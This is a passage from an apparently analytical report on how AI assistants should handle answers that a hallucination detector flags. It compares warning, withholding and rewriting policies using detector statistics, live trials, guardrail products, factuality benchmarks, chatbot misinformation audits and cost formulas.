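A score can also be too high because researchers tried many versions and reported the best. Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on their test set. To estimate how much this inflated their results, they repeatedly picked the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the test answers and scored it on the other half. Picking the best inflated AUROC by only 0.002 and F1 by 0.007. That is reassuring, but the check covers only some of the choices, and both halves come from the same benchmark.

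Mixing answers from different models inflated the score much more. The probe's AUROC of 0.894 comes from the pooled answers of six models, some of which gave unsupported answers about five times as often as others. On pooled answers, a detector scores higher if it rates the weak models' answers as more suspect than GPT-4's, but that doesn't help an archive that uses one model. When computed separately for each model, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.857, and it was 0.811 for GPT-4.

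At the default threshold, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 for the two models that had unsupported content in roughly 10% of their answers. Some of that fall comes from the base-rate effect described earlier. But the archive's rate is also 10%, so 0.40 is a better guide to the probe's performance there than 0.763.

### From the screen to the user's decision

Suppose a new detector really does catch more of the archive's unsupported drafts, with no more false alarms. What visitors gain from it depends on the policy. Let $U$ be the number of unsupported drafts, $d$ the share that the detector flags, and $k$ the share of flagged unsupported drafts that visitors end up not accepting. If visitors accept everything without a flag, the number of unsupported answers they accept is

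$$U(1 - d\,k)$$

Withholding makes $k$ equal to 1, if visitors don't find the same error elsewhere. Under a warning, $k$ depends on how many visitors check and how many of those find the error. The table uses the two rates from the earlier section on warnings, with 100 unsupported drafts:

| Policy | Old detector flags 80 | New detector flags 90 | Errors prevented by the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
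| Withhold flagged drafts | 20 accepted | 10 accepted | 10 |
| Warn; 30% check, and all find the error | 76 | 73 | 3 |
| Warn; 30% check, and 37% of those find it | 91 | 90 | 1 |

The same improvement in a detector prevents ten errors under one policy and one under another. It could prevent more if people also took flags more seriously when they came from a better detector. In the puzzle study, hedges based on the answer key worked better than hedges based on a poor detector, but most new detectors improve on the old ones by much less than that.

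Language models did well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them in a randomized trial made no better decisions than people who searched online or relied on their own judgment. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes the trial, in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as going to a hospital.

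The trial tested models, not detectors, but its explanations apply to detectors too. Participants often didn't know what information to give, and small changes in a question produced very different answers. A detector tested on complete, well-worded questions may do worse on the questions people actually ask. The replies also mixed good and bad advice. Participants struggled to tell the two apart, and a warning on the whole reply wouldn't help them do so.

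### What live trials have measured

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a nine-day trial that randomly assigned 19,118 customers with questions about a company's referral bonus program to one of five support systems. One system was the company's existing bot. The table compares the other four systems' results in the trial with their results in an offline test, where a language model flagged answers that made unsupported claims or broke the company's response rules.

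| System | Flagged in the offline test | Critical errors found by experts, live | Closed without a human operator, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | not reported | 85.2% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 3.1% | 82.2% |
| Rewarded for support and for operators' style | 23.5% | 2.8% | 78.6% |
| Rewarded for support, final version | 8.6% | 0.9% | 84.4% |

The offline test correctly predicted which system would make fewer errors, but it understated the relative difference. Experts found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitator's live answers and 0.6% of the final version's, a much larger ratio than the offline test's 13.6 to 8.6. The offline test used only conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, so it was probably harder than normal traffic. The system trained on operators' style had far more flags than the imitator but about as many critical errors.

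GPT-5.5 had twice the final version's offline rate and still closed slightly more conversations. An operator who judged systems only by closed conversations would have chosen GPT-5.5 and missed any difference in unsupported claims. Closing a conversation doesn't show that the customer got a correct answer, so Stoianov and colleagues also tracked repeat contact. In a second trial, repeat contact fell from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the final version.

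Offline scores can closely predict live results when developers build them for that purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95, over ten versions of a model, between changes in how often users clicked a "love" reaction and an offline score trained to predict that reaction. But users may love an unsupported answer, so such a score could predict their reactions very well without measuring whether answers are supported.

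*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) sets out three requirements for such predictions: the training labels have to match the outcome, the scoring program has to work on the new assistant's replies, and the test questions have to reflect the difference between the groups in the live trial. The study froze its scoring program before testing it on later trials, which guards against the kind of repeated selection that Rathmayr and colleagues worried about.

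Predicting what a system will display is easier than predicting how users will respond. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), an offline replay predicted that a new support assistant would less often offer to connect people to a human. In a live trial with about 1,300 users in each group, the share of replies with such an offer did fall, from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The gain was smaller in a later test with more users.

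How a product presents its output can matter as much as the model. GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that hiding suggestions a programmer had already ignored reduced dismissals per user by 22.4%, with no change to the model. A new model and matching changes to the display reduced them by 10.1%, measured against a different baseline.

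*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest live test of an abstain policy. The system carries out customer support steps itself when a confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise hands over to a human operator. In a trial with about 15,000 customers per group, operators spent 139 seconds of active time per customer with the system, compared with 227 seconds without it. Operators who graded the results without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness. The trial shows that selective automation can save time without an obvious loss of quality, but a human took over whenever the system abstained, whereas the archive's visitors might get no answer.

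None of these trials compares a warning, a withheld answer and a rewritten one. Microsoft reported a month of live traffic from its rewriting service, but counted blocked outputs and didn't measure what users accepted. Kireyev gives one reason trials of refusals are rare. For dangerous requests, the comparison group would have to receive answers the company would normally refuse to give. Companies that rent a model from a provider also can't adjust when it refuses. Neither obstacle applies to the archive, which controls its own detector and already shows visitors every answer.

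### A trial of the three policies

The archive could randomly assign each visitor to one of three versions of its assistant. All three would use the same model, pages, detector and threshold, and would show unflagged answers the same way. When the detector flags a draft, one version would show it with the suspect sentence highlighted, one would withhold it, and one would rewrite it once and withhold the rewrite if that is flagged too.

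Each visitor should stay in the same version throughout the trial. If the archive assigned each question to a version separately, someone who got a refusal could ask again and get the same draft with a warning. The trial should also run for several weeks, since a shorter one couldn't show whether regular users stop paying attention to warnings.

The system would store every draft, including those it withholds or replaces. Graders would then check a random sample of drafts and final answers against the archive's pages, in mixed order and with the warnings removed. They shouldn't know which version an answer came from or what score the detector gave it.

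| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions that got an answer, out of all questions asked |
| Accepted errors | Unsupported answers that visitors relied on, per 1,000 questions asked |
| Accepted good answers | Supported answers that visitors relied on, per 1,000 questions asked |
| Time | From the first question until the visitor has an answer or gives up, including phone calls and other searches |
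| Return visits | The same question within 48 hours, and new questions within a month |

The archive needs both counts of accepted answers, because an assistant that refused every question would have no accepted errors. It also needs to separate repeated questions from new ones when users return, because someone who asks the same question the next day probably didn't get what they needed, while someone with a new question probably did.

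Acceptance is the hardest outcome to measure, because a log doesn't show whether a visitor believed an answer. The archive could contact a random sample of visitors a day later and ask what they did with the answer and whether they checked it. It shouldn't ask while they are still reading, since the question might prompt them to check. People who got a refusal may be less willing to reply, so the archive should compare response rates between the versions.

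To find out how many graded answers the trial needs, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates it has to tell apart. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 graded answers per version, or 9,600 for all three versions. At two minutes per answer, that is 320 hours of grading. Allowing for three comparisons between the versions raises the requirement to about 4,300 answers per version.

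The formula assumes independent answers, but one visitor's questions are often about the same subject and get answers with the same errors. If each visitor contributes $m$ graded answers with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the archive has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With three answers per visitor and a correlation of 0.2, 3,200 becomes about 4,500. Grading only one randomly chosen answer per visitor avoids the problem.

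Earlier estimates of the archive's unsupported rate were 10% with warnings, 2.4% with withholding and 3.1% with rewriting. The archive would need to grade about 150 answers per version to distinguish warnings from withholding, but about 8,600 per version to distinguish withholding from rewriting. It can reduce the work by grading mostly flagged drafts, because the system treats unflagged drafts the same way in all three versions, so graders can assess them as one group. It still has to ask visitors in each version about unflagged answers, in case warnings make people trust those answers more.

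A live trial is a poor way to compare two detectors when the system responds to suspect answers with a warning. In the earlier table, the better detector reduced accepted errors from 76 to 73 per 1,000 questions when 30% of visitors checked. Detecting that difference in a trial would take about 120,000 graded answers per group.

The archive could instead run both detectors on every draft and let only the old one affect what visitors see. If the archive sets thresholds so that each detector flags 17% of drafts, graders need to label only the drafts on which the two disagree. Suppose each detector flags 40 drafts per 1,000 that the other passes, and 12 of the new detector's 40 are unsupported, compared with 2 of the old one's. The new detector would then catch 10 more unsupported drafts per 1,000 at the same coverage, and graders would need to label only 80 drafts per 1,000 to find this out.

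## What do AI companies do in practice?

Companies that sell software for checking AI answers mostly let the customer choose the policy. Of the five products described here, three can withhold a suspect answer, two can attach a warning and one can rewrite it. Consumer chatbots have moved toward answering everything. In one series of audits, the share of news prompts that leading chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero in a year. They also repeated more falsehoods, but the evidence that one change caused the other is weak.

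### Five guardrail products

Guardrail software sits between a language model and its users and checks what the model writes. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, part of an open-source program that routes requests to language models. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell similar checks to their cloud customers, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* (AWS), *Groundedness detection* (Microsoft) and *Check grounding with RAG* (Google Cloud).

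| Product | What it compares the answer with | What it can do with a suspect answer | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluGate | Results from tools the model called, such as a search | Warn the application, warn the user, block, or only log | No stated default; the examples warn the application |
| NeMo Guardrails, fact check | Retrieved text | Refuse to answer | No check until the developer switches it on |
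| NeMo Guardrails, hallucination check | Two more answers from the model | Warn or block | No check until the developer switches it on |
| Amazon Bedrock | The source and the question | Block, or only report | Blocks answers that score below the operator's threshold |
| Microsoft | The source | Report, explain or rewrite | Reports; rewriting is optional |
| Google | The source, sentence by sentence | Return scores and citations | The application decides |

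An archive that installed one of these products without thinking about policy could therefore end up withholding flagged answers, showing them without a warning, or not checking answers at all.

### HaluGate and NeMo Guardrails

HaluGate first uses a small classifier to decide whether a question needs checking. Requests for poems, programming help and opinions skip the check, partly because a detector might otherwise flag unsupported claims in a poem. For factual questions, a second model marks the words that the tool results don't support, and a third compares each marked passage with those results. "Monday to Friday" would get a severity of 4 because the archive's page contradicts it, and "Entry is free" would get 2 because the page doesn't mention fees. If the third model finds that the page does support the marked words, HaluGate drops the flag.

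vLLM reports that the second model, used alone, misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that about a third of its flags are wrong. The third model can remove false alarms, but it only checks text the second has flagged, so it can't catch hallucinations the second missed. vLLM doesn't give an accuracy figure for the two models together.

HaluGate's examples all use the "header" action, which puts the warning in a part of the web response that software reads but people normally don't see. The application can then show a disclaimer, send the answer to a human reviewer, or block only severe contradictions. If the archive's developers ignored the warning, visitors would read "Entry is free" without a warning. The "body" action writes the warning into the answer itself.

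When a factual question has no tool results to check the answer against, HaluGate sensibly labels the answer as unverified instead of passing it. The full check adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile, which is too little delay to justify skipping it.

NeMo Guardrails' fact check uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and refuses if the score is below 0.5. The model outputs only yes or no, so raising the threshold to 0.8 would change nothing. An operator who wants to adjust the balance between questions answered and errors needs another detector the toolkit supports, such as AlignScore, which gives graded scores.

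If the judge is a reasoning model and uses up its token allowance before reaching a verdict, the toolkit scores the answer as 0 and blocks it, whether or not the evidence supports it. NVIDIA advises developers to set an allowance large enough for both the reasoning and the verdict. If an archive's refusals jump after it changes the judge, a low allowance is one cause to rule out before concluding that more answers are unsupported.

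The toolkit's other check needs no source. It generates two more answers and uses a language model to judge whether the original agrees with them. The developer can then block the answer or follow it with a warning, such as "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." The warning covers the whole answer, so the visitor can't tell which sentence to check. In the medical-question experiment described earlier, a score for the whole answer didn't clearly help people reject wrong answers.

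Developers also have to request either check for each kind of question they want checked. This saves time on small talk, but any kind they forget goes unchecked.

### The cloud services

Amazon's check gives two scores, one for whether the source supports the answer and one for whether the answer addresses the question. Higher scores are better, so raising the threshold blocks more answers, whereas raising it on the archive's detector blocks fewer. The second score catches supported answers that don't address the question, which the other checks can miss, such as a reply that gives the opening hours when a visitor asks about fees.

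What counts as unsupported depends on which of two tiers the operator chooses. In the Classic tier, the default, anything the source doesn't state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. For example, if a page lists the reading room's opening days as Tuesday to Friday and the assistant tells a visitor it is closed on Mondays, the Classic tier may lower the answer's score. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. AWS warns customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data, since the same answer can score differently.

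An answer is also harder to withhold if the application shows text as the model writes it. AWS warns that a user may receive a whole irrelevant response before the check flags it.

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using the setting that blocks nothing to find false alarms and misses before the guardrail affects customers. The archive could run this setting for a few weeks and label a sample of the answers before deciding what to withhold.

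Microsoft's service is the only one of the five that rewrites text. Its quicker mode reports whether the text is supported, and a slower mode explains each flag. An optional correction feature, still in preview, returns a revised text. Given a summary with the patient name Kevin and a source with the name Jane, it returns "The patient name is Jane." Microsoft's other examples correct an interest rate, the date of a battle and a version number. In all four, the source contradicts the text and contains the right answer. None shows what the service does with an addition like "Entry is free" when the source contains nothing to replace it with. The company's earlier production service checked revised text a second time, but Microsoft doesn't describe such a check for this one.

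The same check can have a different default when a developer uses it through other software. LangChain, a library for building AI applications, offers a component that runs Microsoft's check after the model answers. Developers can set the component to "error" or "continue". The default is "error", which presumably stops flagged answers.

Google's service returns an overall support score, which is roughly the share of the answer's claims that the source supports. For a claim that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, the service gives no citation, because only half of the sentence is true. An answer that combines this claim with a correct sentence about the director scores 0.54. A cutoff of 0.6 on the overall score would still let some unsupported sentences through. The archive's answer about the reading room, with one unsupported sentence in three, would score about 0.67, and a ten-sentence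 answer with one invention would score about 0.9. Google Cloud also offers a score for each claim, which would suit the archive better. The service's default of 0.6 is a threshold for citing a source and doesn't block anything.

### What AA-Omniscience rewards

The models themselves also decide when to decline, and the OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed earlier report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

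AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of factual questions, gives models an incentive to decline some questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy over all questions, the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly), and a net score from −100 to 100 (right answers minus wrong ones). Like TruthRL's reward, the net score favors guessing whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The archive's limit of 5% unsupported answers is far stricter. The benchmark also tests factual recall, so a good score doesn't show that a model will stick to the archive's pages.

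Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. Subtracting one from the other implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, out of all questions. Before Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026, Jackson and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The same arithmetic gives these results, which could each be off by a point or so because of rounding:

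| | Fable 5.1, old questions | Fable 5.2, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 79% |
| Wrong | 24% | 12% |
| Partly right or declined | 9% | 9% |
| Hallucination rate | 73% | 57% |

Both models declined equally often (third row), so declining more doesn't explain the improvement. Easier questions don't explain it either, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

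The models rank quite differently by hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. On the old questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Models as small as LFM3-1.7B and MiniCPM5-1B can't know the answers to many specialist questions, so they presumably got these rates by declining to answer most of them. An operator who picked a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that rarely answers.

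When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of their models' accuracy. So companies with similar scores made different choices about when to answer.

Artificial Analysis also uses two of the measures in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Sebastian Raschka, who explains how the index works, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total, and the "non-hallucination rate" contributes 5%. If the index simply adds these percentages, it has an odd consequence. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 got about 790 right and 120 wrong, which earns

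$$10 \times 0.79 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{120}{210}\right) = 10.04$$

points. Suppose it had correctly answered ten of the questions it declined. It would then earn

$$10 \times 0.80 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{120}{200}\right) = 10.00$$

points, slightly fewer than before. Ten more right answers would shrink the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the same 120 errors would count for more. The effect is tiny, but a company trying to raise its score would have no reason to recover those ten answers.

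### Do chatbots repeat more falsehoods because they decline less?

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to Euronews (2025), researchers pick ten false claims and write three prompts for each: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot fails if it repeats the claim or refuses to answer.

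NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots' refusals and other non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" and blames real-time web search, which led chatbots to answer more often and to rely on unreliable pages.

The numbers are correct, but they make the change look bigger than it was. In August 2024, the chatbots answered only 69% of prompts and repeated a falsehood in response to 18%, which is 26% of the answers they gave. A year later, they answered every prompt and repeated a falsehood in 35% of their answers. The rate among answers therefore rose by about a third rather than doubling.

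The reports from the months in between fit NewsGuard's explanation less well. This table combines the August 2025 figures with those from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), its report for June 2025 and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked the claim | Falsehoods among answers given |
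|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

By July 2025, non-responses had fallen by 26 percentage points, while falsehoods had risen by only 2. Correct debunkings had replaced nearly all of the lost non-responses. Falsehoods then rose by 15 points in a single month, although non-responses could fall by only 5 more. At least 10 points of that rise must therefore have a cause other than the drop in non-responses.

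The choice of claims is the most likely explanation. NewsGuard attributed the high rate in June 2025 to a month of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Each audit uses ten claims, so a claim that fools every chatbot adds 10 percentage points to the rate. The number of chatbots also varied between ten and eleven.

Web search may still have made the answers worse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that during the year developers both gave chatbots web access and had them answer more prompts. Nobody tested the same chatbots with and without search, so NewsGuard inferred the cause from the timing. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate for January 2026 was just over 28%. That is lower than in August 2025, but the claims tested were different again, so it's hard to call it a trend.

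If search is the problem, the guardrail products above wouldn't solve it, because a falsehood copied from a propaganda site, like the archive's outdated opening hours, has a source that supports it.

### Chatbots, search summaries and ordinary search

A more recent test had more encouraging results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access and to the largest search engines. An answer passed only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

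On average, the chatbots passed about three quarters of the time. Unlike NewsGuard's audit, this test used only state propaganda and included no malicious requests. But it counted partly right answers as failures, so the standard wasn't lenient.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. So for these questions, a chatbot that declined to answer and sent people to a search engine could leave them worse off, which is consistent with the earlier calculation showing that the benefit of withholding an answer depends on where people go next.

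The summaries also show that a system can answer fewer questions without being more accurate. Google displayed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of them debunked the claim. Microsoft's Bing displayed one for fewer than half, and most of those failed to debunk it. The companies say little about how they decide when to show a summary, so it's unclear whether Bing withholds summaries to avoid doubtful answers. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. That removed the known errors, but Bing's accuracy on questions that reporters haven't tested is still unknown.

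Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Microsoft said that it tells users they are dealing with AI and encourages them to check the sources. This is a general disclaimer, which is the kind of warning supported by the weakest evidence.

Some answers gave a warning only after stating the false claim. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than nothing but doubted its value to someone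 who has to scroll past the falsehood to reach it. The archive's highlight design avoids this problem by flagging the doubtful sentence itself.

Wack's research offers some support for NewsGuard's view of search. In a working paper, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Among the answers NPR reviewed, state-aligned sources also appeared more often when Anthropic's Claude failed than when it succeeded. Both findings suggest that unreliable sources lead to inaccurate answers, but neither shows that adding search made chatbots worse overall.

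None of these tests counted unsupported claims in the sense used for the archive. NPR cites one that did, in which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. If errors were independent, a summary with five claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

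Some users already regenerate answers by hand. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and then summarize them again. In his experience, the second answer is usually better. This method gives the model a new instruction, unlike a plain retry. Caulfield didn't measure how often it makes a good answer worse.

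### When the answer needs a caveat

Tests of chatbots' answers about public services find less obvious failures. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on 22 of those questions, ranging from simple facts to rules on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers on five criteria, including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and recognized that its information might be out of date.

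Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old rules or figures as current, and others gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases, answers changed in substance from day to day, or a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't fix the answers that ignored national differences, because readers need to be told in the answer itself that, for example, a rule applies only in England. Guardrails may miss such omissions because they check only the claims an answer makes. Withholding the answer would protect a reader in Scotland from the wrong rule but deprive a reader in England of the right one. Asking where the reader lives would serve both better, but none of the five guardrail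 products lists that as an action.

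## When is each policy the better choice?

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a bad answer does and on whether anyone checks it. Unless most visitors check the answers, showing the archive's flagged drafts with a warning is better than withholding them only if the harm from a bad answer is at most slightly greater than the benefit of a good one. Rewriting a draft once, and withholding it if it fails again, is better than withholding it immediately under a much wider range of conditions. These results come from a simple rule that weighs harm against benefit, and the harm, its most important input, is the hardest to measure.

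### A cost rule for a flagged answer

Let $p$ be the chance that a draft flagged by the detector is unsupported, $B$ the value of a good answer to the user, and $L$ the harm if the user accepts a bad one. Let $h$ be the rate at which users check answers and $k$ the effort a check takes. We assume for now that a check always reveals the truth.

Withholding the draft counts as zero. With a warning, the user gets a good answer with probability $1-p$, whether or not they check. If the answer is bad, those who check reject it and the rest accept it. Everyone who checks pays $k$. A warning is therefore worth

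$$V_{\text{warn}} = (1-p)B - (1-h)\,pL - hk$$

and beats withholding when this is above zero. Users who discard every flagged answer don't affect the choice, because they end up with nothing under either policy.

If nobody checks, the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

which is Chow's rule for the character reader. Setting his costs to $W_c = -B$ for a correct reading, $W_r = 0$ for a rejection and $W_e = L$ for an error gives $t = B/(B+L)$. If everyone checks, $L$ drops out, and a warning is better whenever a check costs less than $(1-p)B$.

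### The archive's numbers

At the archive, 47% of flagged drafts are unsupported, so $p = 0.47$. Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a check subtracts 0.2. In the earlier example, rewriting 170 flagged drafts once gave visitors about 109 good answers and 10 bad ones. The value per flagged draft is therefore $0.64 - 0.058L$, minus a penalty for the wait.

| What the archive does with a flagged draft | Worth per draft | Beats withholding while $L$ is below |
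|---|---|---|
| Warn, nobody checks | $0.53 - 0.47L$ | 1.1 |
| Warn, 30% check | $0.47 - 0.33L$ | 1.4 |
| Warn, 80% check | $0.37 - 0.094L$ | 3.9 |
| Rewrite once, withhold failures | $0.64 - 0.058L$ | 11 |
| The same, but the detector misses half of bad second drafts | $0.64 - 0.14L$ | 4.4 |

If waiting carries no penalty, rewriting with the original detector beats all three warnings at every level of harm. If waiting carries the same penalty as checking an answer, rewriting's limit falls from 11 to about 7.6. If everyone who saw a warning checked the answer, the warning would be worth 0.33 at every level of harm, which is more than rewriting is worth once $L$ passes about 5.4.

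Checks often fail in practice. In the Theta experiment, only 37% of people who opened a link got the right answer. If only 37% of checks expose a bad answer, the limit is about 1.1 in all three warning rows, because near that level of harm the burden of checking about equals its benefit.

All these figures are illustrative. An operator can measure $p$ by labelling a sample of flagged drafts, and can estimate the cost of a check from the staff time it takes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates review cost by multiplying reviewers' total time by their hourly rate. Small experiments have measured how often rewriting works. Surveys cover how often people check AI output in general, but this report has no measurements from live use of how often they check flagged answers.

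The values of $B$ and $L$ in the table are assumptions. $L$ is an average over all unsupported answers, including true ones that do no harm.

### Setting an error limit from costs

Operators usually choose a limit on the error rate instead of putting a number on the harm from each error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) connects the two by setting the limit to the harm from abstaining divided by the harm from an error. The limit is therefore strict for extracting medical terms, where abstaining does little harm, and looser for answering customers' questions.

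The ratio is right for the riskiest answer worth showing, but too lenient as a limit on the average. Suppose $L = 9$, so that the archive should show an answer only if its chance of being unsupported is below 10%. In the earlier sample of 500 labelled answers, raising the threshold adds these answers:

| Change in threshold | Answers added | Unsupported among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 8 (8%) |
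| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| 0.8 to no threshold | 50 | 25 (50%) |

The archive should stop at 0.6, where 3.5% of all the answers shown are unsupported. If it allowed 10% of all the answers shown to be unsupported, it would show all 500, and the harm from the 50 unsupported answers would exactly cancel the value of the 450 supported ones.

An operator doesn't need a precise probability for each draft to apply the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the cutoff a case is on. If the cutoff is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

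### Confidence targets in tests

In the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed using the same arithmetic to grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

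They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering pays only if the model's chance of being right is above $t$. This is the cost rule with $B = 1$, $L = t/(1-t)$ and no checking. A target of 0.9 treats a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right one is good. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

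Kalai and colleagues call it "impractical" to match the penalty to real harm, because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They argue instead for stating a target, which they say allows objective grading even if the number is arbitrary. Stating the target also means a single model could score best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often will do better on some tests and one that abstains more often will do better on others.

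Writing the archive's target into the prompt may not change how often a model answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models still answered almost everything. On a very hard test, all ten models scored better when the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count or be treated as an abstention. But at penalties of 10 or more, all ten still scored below zero on average, so declining every question would have done better. How much it helps to make this decision outside the model depends on how good the confidence estimates are.

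The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the numerical target in the prompt does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a target of 0.75. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also describes a newer study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

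Training can make a model respond to a confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

He and colleagues trace earlier failures to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. If the attempts include only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty. This may also explain why changing the reward for abstaining had little effect in the TruthRL experiments.

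### A drafting aid for an expert

A warning suits an expert who will check the draft anyway. Suppose a lawyer uses an assistant to draft a brief and checks every flagged citation. The lawyer loses only 0.05 per check, having to read the source in any case. The warning is then worth 0.48 however harmful an error would be, and rewriting is worth more only if $L$ is below about 2.8. The lawyer can also correct a bad citation, a benefit the formula leaves out.

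Not everyone checks, however. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support. The tracker doesn't show how often lawyers check, because it leaves out filings without such errors and includes some people who had no lawyer. But if a lawyer left just 5% of the flagged citations unchecked, warning would be better than withholding only while $L$ was below about 20, and a court sanction could easily exceed that. The drafting software could raise the checking rate by keeping a flagged citation out of the final document until the lawyer has opened the source.

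### A public health chatbot

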